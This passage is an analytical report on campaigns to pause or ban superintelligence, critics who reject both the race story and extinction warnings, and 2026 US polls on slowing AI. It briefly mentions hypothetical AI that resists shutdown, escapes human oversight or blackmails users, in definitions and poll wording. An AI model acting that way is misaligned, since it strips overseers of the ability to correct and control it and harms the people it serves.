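He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. Countries have limited their spread, he argues, and superintelligence should be easier to prevent because nobody has it yet. He asks readers to imagine how the United States would have reacted if North Korea had been trying to build the world's first nuclear weapon. But the United States is the country closest to superintelligence, so the hydrogen bomb is a better comparison. Nobody had one in 1949 either, and Truman went ahead with developing it.

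Miller prefers to compare a pause with climate policy. He told Foot that "we are not asking people to stop using energy", only asking companies not to develop the next generation of AI. He has a point, since a handful of companies would have to change what they do and everyone else could keep the AI they have. But the comparison leaves out the future benefits that people would wait longer for, and that delay is Amodei's main worry.

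Campaigners also say that most people don't want this race, and the coalition behind the declaration published a poll with that finding. A legislator who knows that voters want a pause has less reason to assume that it will fail, although public opposition doesn't show that anyone can stop AI. PauseAI describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its campaigners but said she could not act without public support.

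Campaigners also face the public's own sense of helplessness. Krueger thinks getting people to understand the danger is half the task, and the other half is showing them they still have power. His essay is stirring on this point but not always careful. He writes that his cause is just and the truth is on his side, "and that means we can win", but the first commenter replied that it doesn't mean that.

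### What divides the groups

The difference between a pause and a prohibition shrinks when someone has to write the law. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, describes it as AI that can, among other things, escape human oversight. Under either definition, a regulator couldn't be sure that a system was illegal until somebody had built it. An effective ban therefore has to restrict earlier steps, and lgonza notes that ControlAI's policies do target "precursor technologies". The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office calls for both a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written its rules.

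The campaigns differ more fundamentally over whether to warn of extinction or of lost human purpose. ControlAI opens with extinction, while the declaration never mentions it and warns instead of people losing their place as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions". The phrase "race to replace" also cleverly turns the industry's own metaphor of a race, in which the public cheers for its side, into one that the public loses whichever company wins.

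PauseAI UK takes a position between the two. It treats job losses and killer robots as serious in their own right and as a "stepping stone" towards worrying about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for starting with something more concrete, but admits that ControlAI's small team won over more than a hundred parliamentarians with the extinction argument. Perhaps that argument works better in a private meeting than on a poster because a politician can ask questions.

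Both sorts of campaigner can sign the same demand for now, but they might disagree about when to lift the prohibition. Scientific agreement that superintelligence can be controlled should satisfy those who fear only extinction, but not those who fear replacement, since a perfectly obedient machine could still take over people's work and relationships. The 2025 statement's condition of public buy-in allows for this disagreement but doesn't settle it, because the statement doesn't say who would judge whether the public had agreed.

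The best evidence on whether expert authority or mass membership works better comes from ControlAI, which has tried some of each. Its British supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures. Most of the rest came through about 160 meetings. A few well-briefed advisers are therefore far better at collecting signatures than thousands of correspondents, but the signatures have not persuaded the government to act. PauseAI is betting that ministers will respond only to a constituency whose votes they could lose. Neither group has yet shown that its method produces a law.

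The groups also have to decide how closely to align with a political party. ControlAI and PauseAI UK call themselves strictly non-partisan, and the declaration's endorsers range from Bannon to Ralph Nader. However, Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that the proposed ban has become a cause of the left in Washington. Evitable has tried both approaches, endorsing the declaration alongside Bannon and then joining the October walkout with the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group.

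lgonza's comparison contains a warning about relying on one party. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak, and 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. A broad coalition is safer in that respect, but its breadth is easy to overstate. The organisations endorsing the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, which has political weight, and also a sports photography website and a German network for research into extraterrestrial intelligence. Nor does Bannon's signature bring any Republican votes with it.

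### "Our rivals would carry on"

The campaigns mostly accept that a pause in one country would be futile if another country simply took the lead, and they treat this as a reason for a treaty. The 2023 open letter called for a pause that included "all key actors", ControlAI wants to stop superintelligence from being built "by anyone, anywhere", and PauseAI wants a global agreement.

The campaigns' weak point is that they are lobbying national legislatures. A British ban would bind Google DeepMind in London, but its American parent company could move the work to California. Sobel presents his bill as a way to make the government face the threat, and wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to start international talks. Miller adds that Britain has influence as the home of DeepMind and the host of the first AI Safety Summit. That influence might help start talks, but it wouldn't oblige the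 United States or China to agree to anything.

PauseAI UK argues that major powers would agree to a pause because enforcing one is in the interest of each of them until someone knows how to make advanced AI safe. In the example of the two developers, this is the case where racing endangers the racer, and reassurance may then be enough. The argument depends on both governments believing in the danger, which is why the campaigns put so much effort into explaining it.

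Another worry is that PauseAI's plan would give one institution extraordinary power. Once researchers learn how to make superhuman AI safe, an international agency would control any such system before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement. As a safeguard, any sufficiently large group of countries could veto a release, so that they could demand a share of the benefits or protection from an authoritarian government. But the veto could also let one bloc block a release indefinitely.

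Some sympathetic readers doubt that protest can get that far. One roughly estimated the chance that PauseAI UK's million-person march would happen and lead to negotiations. He gave 50 percent to the protests continuing to double, 10 percent to an AI disaster that alarms the public, and 10 percent to the government responding, for a combined chance of half a percent. Miller replied that the last two are not independent, since a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster, and he put the chance of such a disaster at 30 percent. If the chance of a response after such a disaster were, say, 50 percent, the combined chance would be 7.5 percent.

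## Why do some critics reject both the race story and warnings of extinction?

Some critics, many of them from linguistics, sociology and the humanities, doubt that AI could soon surpass people at nearly everything. AI companies and campaigners for a pause mostly agree that it could. The critics argue that warnings of extinction, even from people asking for a ban, strengthen the claim that AI development is inevitable, because they make AI companies sound almost limitlessly powerful.

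System Malfunction's *A discussion with Alex Hanna* quotes the linguist Emily Bender as saying that boosters think AI is inevitable, imminent and hugely powerful and will solve all our problems, while doomers think the same except that it will kill us all. Bender wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and according to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they regard stories of doom as an especially clever kind of hype. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender said that AGI is "not inevitable nor possibly even real".

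Saying that superintelligence isn't inevitable is different from doubting that it can be built. Krueger also says that it isn't inevitable, but he wants to stop companies from building it because he thinks they could. Bender doubts that they could.

### Reluctant guardians

The fullest version of the argument is *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine by James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. In his account, a company head who warns that AI could destroy humanity is also telling investors that the product is immensely powerful. The danger makes it seem vital that somebody responsible builds AI first, and the company offers to do it. Since less careful rivals are close behind, going fast becomes the cautious choice. Voters and legislators, who supposedly can't understand the technology, have to trust the people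 who do. Companies thus become "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role said to require huge investment and very little regulation. O'Sullivan writes that tech leaders mean "you can't stop us" when they say that nobody can stop progress.

O'Sullivan finds the same assumption in the field's vocabulary. "Alignment", the usual word for making AI do what people want, implies that superhuman AI will exist and that controlling it is a technical problem rather than a political one. Forecasts reinforce the assumption too. Since the middle of the last century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks such a date is useful because it is near enough to justify spending now but too distant for forecasters to be held to it.

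The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar complaint about AGI. Its *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI, since people assume that if one company doesn't achieve it, another will. The institute's *Artificial Power* says the question to ask is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. People also use the term AGI to mean different things. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes OpenAI's former chief scientist leading chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

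Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026) also blames journalists. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Ball was dismayed that reporters assumed the people making AI must know best how dangerous it is. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has exploited this deference for years by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose work no one else can understand.

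### Who gains from the warnings?

This argument fits Altman much better than it fits Krueger or MIRI. A company head who says that AI could kill everyone, so his careful company should build it first, is asking for trust and money. Someone who gives the same warning to argue for a ban is asking governments to take the work away from the companies. O'Sullivan mostly treats both as parts of one discourse. The argument also fits Hinton poorly, since he left Google to speak more freely about the danger.

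Not everyone in the industry finds talk of doom useful, either. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) point out in *The Stories We Govern By* that Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* treats concern about existential risk as an enemy of growth. A technology investor would be unlikely to write that if such concern were reliably good for business.

O'Sullivan's best evidence about motives is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and he returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's guardianship was always about profit. This may be too sweeping, but the episode is a good reason not to rely on a company to restrain itself. However, it doesn't show whether the danger is real, and a campaigner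 for prohibition could cite it just as easily.

Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest a camp for people who think both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. O'Sullivan is closer to this camp than his tone implies. His remedies include requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system, and international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. Many campaigners for a pause would support both. He disagrees with them more about which harms deserve attention now and whether experts or the public should decide.

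### Four ways to say no

These critics answer the claim of inevitability by pointing to people who are already refusing AI or building it differently. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (Duarte, Kherroubi Garcia and colleagues, 2025) sorts such efforts into the four groups in its title. The AI Resist List, a public database that researchers and journalists launched in May 2026, uses the same groups.

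*Crafting Participatory Tech Futures* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) defines resisting as organising against AI technologies and practices because they perpetuate social and economic injustice. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) gives the example of Project Jupiter, a giant data centre planned for southern New Mexico as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. An environmental law group sued the county on behalf of residents, who allege that officials broke transparency laws and committed large sums of public financing despite serious risks to health and the environment.

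Refusing is more local or personal, and can be as simple as keeping language models out of a course. Molnar gives a more theatrical example from Quilicura, a working-class municipality outside Santiago, Chile. Residents set up a website that looked like a chatbot but sent every question to a local person. In 12 hours they answered 25,000 prompts from 68 countries. They wanted users to stop and think about what they give up by asking a machine, and about what AI takes from the Maipo River basin, where Quilicura lies.

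Reclaiming means building AI around the needs of a particular community. *Introducing the Resist List* (Ruth and Meyers, 2026) cites Te Hiku Media, which made a speech-recognition tool for the Māori language with the community's consent. Reimagining starts from the future people want and works back to the technology. Ruth and Meyers's example is permacomputing, a movement to make computing less extractive towards people and the planet.

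These cases are good evidence against forced adoption, the claim that people must use AI or be left behind, but weaker evidence about AI development. A company that loses a lawsuit in New Mexico can build its data centre in another state, and nobody in Quilicura slowed the training of a new model. Enough lawsuits would make data centres slower and more expensive to build, as happened with nuclear plants, but one lawsuit doesn't show that this will happen. Molnar doesn't claim that resistance always succeeds, but some has succeeded. In Japan, a union asked a Tokyo labour commission to make IBM disclose the AI data behind its wage decisions, and the dispute ended in agreements in the union's favour.

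Some people who use these ideas have given up on stopping AI. In *Against Inevitability*, Prins advises college teachers in British Columbia and applies the four categories to their courses. She suggests that resistance may no longer be about stopping AI, and asks that teachers at least keep the right to decide whether to use it.

### The "anti-AI" position

Masoumeh Iran Mansouri and David Bailey, a computer scientist and a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, take a much harder line. In *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), they call AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation". Dan McQuillan agrees that the problem is the technology itself, not its misuse, and calls AI "an anti-worker and anti-community technology" in *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*.

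Bailey and Mansouri (2025) don't expect regulation to be enough. They note that technology companies lobbied heavily over the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, and that Meta still refused to sign the code. The heads of 44 large European firms asked the European Commission to withdraw the act. Bailey and Mansouri take the EU's plan to triple its own data-processing capacity as a sign that it too is under pressure to race. They put more hope in strikes and direct action. Hollywood screenwriters won a commitment from the studios in 2023 not to replace script writing with AI, and protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on it.

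The word "irredeemably" is hard to defend because it would have to apply to Te Hiku Media's speech tool, which a community chose to build for its own language. So people who reclaim AI and people who think it irredeemable disagree about something basic, even if they oppose the same companies. Bailey and Mansouri also worry that the EU's law will fail to make AI "safe for human consumption", but an irredeemable technology could never be safe.

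They don't dismiss the risk of extinction, however, and mention Hinton's warning alongside lost jobs and depleted water supplies as a reason to worry. They also concede that an unfettered rollout of AI is currently the most likely outcome. This is a forecast about what people will do, much like Senator Blumenthal's, and they offer it as a reason to organise.

### Are the critics fatalists too?

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all sides treat the future as fixed, including some of the scholars who object most to inevitability. They closely read one manifesto from each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* for people who warn of extinction; Andreessen's manifesto for "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critical scholars. They compared what future each text describes, who wins and loses,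 what role science plays, and how much people can change the outcome.

| Text | What will happen by default | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | A global "off switch" for AI development |
| Andreessen | Markets and technology bring abundance | Regulators and pessimists could get in the way |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing inequality | Communities gain power over research and can refuse to build harmful systems |

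Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each text presents the future as predetermined unless people adopt its remedy. But a future that people can change is not predetermined. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking will ruin his lungs unless he stops is not a fatalist. None of the three texts, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe them, contains the claim that AI will advance in the same way whatever anyone does. DAIR's position is nearly the opposite, and they acknowledge that DAIR explicitly challenges determinism. They have found something closer to a shared habit of offering one disaster (or paradise) and one way to avoid (or reach) it.

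They make a stronger charge against other critical scholars, who they say describe AI's harms as so deeply embedded in society that governing it is futile. That would be fatalism, but they cite two books as support without quoting either, and they add in the next sentence that this school of thought favours regulation and influenced the EU's AI Act. With one text per group, they can show that a critic of inevitability may slip into assuming it, but not how often.

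Oldenburg and Papyshev propose watching what AI systems do, recording the harms, trying out policies on a small scale and revising them. This suits harms that happen repeatedly, such as biased welfare decisions, but not extinction, because nobody could learn from the first case. They raise this objection themselves and answer that most AI failures so far have been observable and gradual, so regulators can improve safeguards as they go. They leave open whether failures will stay that way.

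### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

O'Sullivan argues that governments are preparing for hypothetical machines while neglecting the Amazon warehouse workers whose movements algorithms already dictate, and the poorly paid moderators who view images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. His evidence from policy is mixed. He says President Biden's executive order placed its strongest duties on very large models, but President Trump had replaced that order almost a year before the essay appeared. He also admits that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. He criticises Britain's AI Security Institute for focusing on extreme risks, but according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, it also works on bias and misuse.

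Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

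Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should have made people less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
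| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | up 0.18 | – | up 0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | up 0.36, not significant | up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | down 0.42, borderline | up 0.11, not significant |

Only one of these results favours the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

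Reading about extinction probably doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least not straight away. But O'Sullivan is mainly talking about institutions. Research funders and parliamentary committees have limited money and time, so they have to choose between issues even if individuals can worry about both. He says young researchers choose superintelligence over present harms because that is where the money and prestige are. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study funders, legislators or editors, so his claim about them remains untested.

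People who warn of extinction have drawn a stronger conclusion from the result than Hoes and Gilardi do. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that the distraction claim "simply is not true" and that, in general, people should assume such claims are false. This is fair as a description of public opinion, but it is premature to say the same of budgets. In a University of Zurich summary, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The Pro-Human AI Declaration covers both superintelligence and present harms, which suggests that public debate can address both.

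Another reply is about priorities. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* answers with the principle that the bigger a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Most people think about fire insurance this way. But the principle can't show that a particular danger is likely enough to take seriously, and Hinton said of his 10 percent figure that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can accept the principle and still not worry about it.

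### Can AI still be called overhyped?

Much therefore depends on whether the critics are right about the technology. The announcement for an October 2025 lecture at the University of Washington, *The AI Con with Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna*, asked whether computers were about to surpass people in every way and gave the speakers' answer as "definitely not". Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) offered technical reasons for a similar view. It described every existing AI system, including the large language models behind chatbots, as narrow and useful only within its own domain. On this view, a language model strings together likely words without understanding them, like a "stochastic parrot", a phrase made famous by Bender and her co-authors. Rehak wrote that it can imitate the style of a poem or an academic article, and that "nothing else is possible with this technology".

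Evidence from 2026 contradicts this as a claim about what AI can do. General-purpose models have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they can't have copied those proofs because nobody had written them. They also often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bender and Hanna's list of hype, as Horgan quotes it, included the promise that AI was "on the verge of doing science for us". AI now does this in mathematics, but it has not cured cancer or solved global warming, which were also on the list.

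The sceptics' other arguments are stronger. Rehak also argues that AI systems have no intentions of their own, and that describing them as agents lets the companies that build and deploy them escape blame. Even if a model proves new theorems, that doesn't settle whether it understands anything. His point about blame holds however capable models become. But a system that pursues a harmful goal does the same damage whether or not it has real intentions.

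A model's ability to prove theorems does not mean that superintelligence will follow or that it would kill anyone, but it makes O'Sullivan's history of failed forecasts less reassuring.

AI's progress has done the most damage to the arguments of critics who relied on it being weak. Nobody would need a treaty to stop AI if it didn't work, but now that it does, these critics need another reason to think that people can refuse it. O'Sullivan has one, because he says none of his proposals for democratic control depends on whether AGI arrives. The AI Now Institute's question about unaccountable power doesn't depend on that either, and it is more urgent if the technology works, because an employer's threat to replace staff with software is more credible when the software can do the job.

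## What do polls on slowing or pausing AI show?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Whether a majority also says it wants a pause depends on how pollsters ask the question. Few Americans seem to treat AI as a reason to vote for one candidate over another.

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27 percent said the speed was "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The center draws its panel at random from the population and the margin of error was 2.9 points, so there is little doubt that a majority thought AI was developing too fast.

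But the answer "too fast" doesn't show which policy, if any, someone supports. People may give it because they want companies to stop training more powerful models, because they want Congress to catch up, or because their employer brought in a chatbot without warning. They may also doubt that anyone can do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told Ortutay and Sanders that he couldn't control AI and that "It's going to evolve." Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, said that AI moves fast on its own "once you get that ball rolling", so the speed didn't really bother her. Both seem to accept some version of the inevitability claim, though only Theusch is worried.

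### Slow down, or stop?

Quinnipiac University asked adults what American AI companies should do and gave them four options. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. Another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, which is effectively a pause. The remaining 23 percent chose another option or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, similarly reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

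Other polls seem to show far more support for a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, and the Future of Life Institute asked a similar question that year. In September 2026, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the law that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just proposed.

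| Poll | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30 percent |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slow down (another of the four) | 47 percent |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67 percent |
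| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI until there are guardrails, and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds |

These results differ partly because the polls offered different options. Verasight asked people whether they supported or opposed a pause, so those who wanted AI to slow down could say so only by supporting one. Quinnipiac also offered "slow down" as an option, and 47 percent chose it. If about four in five of them would accept a pause when they had no milder option, total support for a pause would reach two-thirds. So perhaps three in ten Americans prefer a pause to any other policy, while about two-thirds would at least accept one. The three-in-ten figure might be slightly off, because people offered a range of options tend to avoid the extremes.

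Campaigners who say that two-thirds of the public "want" a pause are citing a real figure, but "want" overstates what the polls show. Still, a legislator who voted for a pause would be unlikely to face majority opposition. In Verasight's survey, only 16 percent opposed a pause and 17 percent weren't sure.

Polling on prohibition is harder to interpret. The Sanders–Casar proposal combines a pause with a ban, so one answer about the whole package can't show which part people liked. The proposal also describes superintelligent AI as able to surpass human thinking and resist being shut down. Few people would defend such a system, and many who work at AI companies wouldn't either.

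### Agreeing with whatever is on offer

Some of the support for a pause probably comes from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a questioner proposes. It is strongest among people who have no firm view. Suppose that half the public wants a pause, 30 percent does not, and 20 percent has never thought about it. If three quarters of those who have never thought about it agree with any proposal they hear, 65 percent of the public will say they support a pause. But 45 percent will also agree, if asked, that companies should carry on without one, for a total of 110 percent. Pollsters can detect acquiescence by giving opposite statements to random halves of a sample. They can reduce it by making people choose between positions, as Quinnipiac did.

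Quite a few people seem to lack a firm view about AI policy. When AP-NORC asked about President Trump's handling of AI, 31 percent approved and 67 percent disapproved, leaving almost nobody undecided. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, in which 19 percent approved, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent were not sure. The samples differ, but the most likely reason for the gap is that the online survey made it easier to say "not sure". Among people who took a side, disapproval was about as common in both polls (68 and 73 percent). So up to three in ten people may be giving pollsters an answer they would not have volunteered.

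Wording can make agreement even more likely. The campaign group Demand Progress surveyed 2,000 adults in September 2025. Its questionnaire, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), asks whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three percent said yes. The next question listed is whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Neither question mentions anything that people might lose, and many respondents seem unlikely to say no to the second just after reading about nuclear weapons.

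Verasight's wording is fairer, but it still gives people two reasons to say yes and none to say no. It attributes the idea to "some experts" and describes the pause as temporary.

### What about China?

Framing AI development as a race depends on the public caring who wins. AP-NORC asked how important six goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave limiting environmental damage and economic growth one of those ratings. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, which came last.

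That is awkward for politicians who treat beating China as the purpose of AI policy. But people rated each goal separately, and someone who thinks competition with China is only fairly important might still dislike a pause that put China ahead. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she rejected the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it", but the ratings don't show how many people agree with her.

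In two older polls, people had to choose between caution and speed in developing AI. In December 2025, *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach, to manage AI's risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that has since sued to stop the development of the most advanced models, cites a July 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. In that survey, 75 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose caution over racing ahead.

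Fox News does not campaign to slow AI, so its result is the more persuasive of the two. But the word "careful" makes an approach sound good, and a careful approach is not a pause. Many of the eight in ten may have assumed that America could be careful and still stay ahead. A harder test would be to tell people that China might overtake the United States during a pause, then ask whether they still wanted one. In the report on its June 2026 poll, AIPI (2026) summarised the opponents' argument that premature rules would sacrifice AI's benefits and "cede strategic ground to China". Verasight's question about a pause includes no such argument. Chong and Druckman found that two strong opposing frames tend to cancel out, so support for a pause could fall a good deal once people had heard both sides.

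Pollsters have more often asked people to weigh caution against progress in general. In *Trump and AI*, 76 percent said they prioritised safety and 12 percent innovation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a narrower split from August, when 59 percent thought AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The word "strictly" may explain the gap between 76 and 59 percent, since some people who favour safety don't favour strict rules.

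Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9 percent against. Most of the 64 percent who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast would presumably see slower development as a benefit, so this result may not show that support survives a trade-off. To test that, a question would have to name something people want to keep, such as cheaper goods, new medicines or a military lead.

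### Democrats and Republicans

Majorities in both parties lean towards caution, but the size of the gap between them varies a great deal with the question.

In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought that AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points between the parties. In *Trump and AI*, conducted the same week, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, a gap of seven points. Anyone can therefore present AI as a bipartisan or a partisan cause by choosing which of these results to quote.

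The parties also differ over what the government should try to do. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with countries like China and to grow the economy, while Democrats are more likely to want to protect the environment. They hardly differ on human control, protecting workers or promoting innovation.

Democrats have not always been more suspicious of AI than Republicans. Rutgers found in late 2024 that 56 percent of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. It says attitudes have since shifted along party lines. One explanation is that people trust a technology less when their political opponents are in charge of it, and Trump took office between the two surveys.

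Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow AI, but he hasn't persuaded all his voters. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of the way he was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, while 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent weren't sure. A Republican politician who supported slowing AI would be contradicting the president, but perhaps not many Republican voters.

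### Has opinion changed?

Majorities already thought AI was moving too fast before company heads began calling for a slowdown in September 2026, so those calls may not explain AP-NORC's 64 percent. Fox News reported that six in ten registered voters in its early 2026 poll said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 percent in February. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put it at 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

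The Pew and AP-NORC questions are the easiest to compare, although the answer options differed.

| | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 63 percent | 19 percent | 2 percent | 16 percent |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 64 percent | 27 percent | 8 percent | – |

If Pew had made its undecided respondents choose in February and they had split like everyone else, 75 percent would have said "too fast". If they had all said "about right", the figure would have stayed at 63 percent. Either way, these two polls give no sign that more people thought AI was moving too fast after the September warnings than before. Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September, when 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

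Gallup (2026), which runs a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025, as Semafor reported. Rutgers found that the share of people who felt angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. In the early 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters doubted that federal officials could regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023. That is a problem for campaigners, because the government would have to enforce a pause.

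The change in mood seems to have come mostly between 2025 and the summer of 2026, so the September warnings don't appear to have created the majority that wants AI to go slower. YouGov did describe concern as "rising quickly" in late September, and the warnings may have made people who were already uneasy think the danger was more serious.

### Who paid for the polls

Groups that campaign for regulation, including the Future of Life Institute, Demand Progress and the AI Policy Institute, commissioned several of these surveys. AP-NORC, Quinnipiac, Pew and the broadcasters have less at stake in the results. *Trump and AI* names no sponsor, and none of the polls lists an AI company as a sponsor.

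Sampling matters as well as sponsorship. According to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), the institute recruited 1,007 likely voters for its June poll through web panels, then weighted them by characteristics such as age, education and 2024 vote. Weighting makes a sample resemble the electorate in those respects, but people who join web panels may still be unusual in ways nobody has measured, such as how much they use AI.

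A poll's results don't always reflect its sponsor's interests. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described a poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted in the first half of September for a new organisation. Its founder, Alex Bores, was a candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, a lower share than in any of the independent polls.

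### Agreement is not salience

In the same poll, AI came last when voters said which of 13 issues they cared about. This result was more damaging to the poll's sponsor, Bores's organisation, and it is easier to believe because the organisation had good reason to hope for a higher ranking.

Political scientists call the weight an issue carries in people's votes its salience. Salience can be low even when nearly everyone agrees on the issue, and questions about a single issue tend to exaggerate it. In May 2026, Balara (2026) reported in *Fox News Poll* that 40 percent of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent thought it very urgent. Those voters weren't comparing AI with other concerns, such as the price of food. When respondents had to weigh AI against a dozen other concerns, as in Bores's poll, the urgency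 mostly disappeared.

AI could come last in a ranking of issues and still decide the votes of a small group who care about it intensely, and some people who put jobs first may be thinking about AI. Bores's pollsters had finished by 16 September, so their results would not reflect the effect of any later warnings.

Even voters who care about AI have no obvious party to choose. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Data centres became an issue in several major races before the midterms, but a voter can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use without having any opinion about pausing AI.

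## Which messages about AI risk persuade people?

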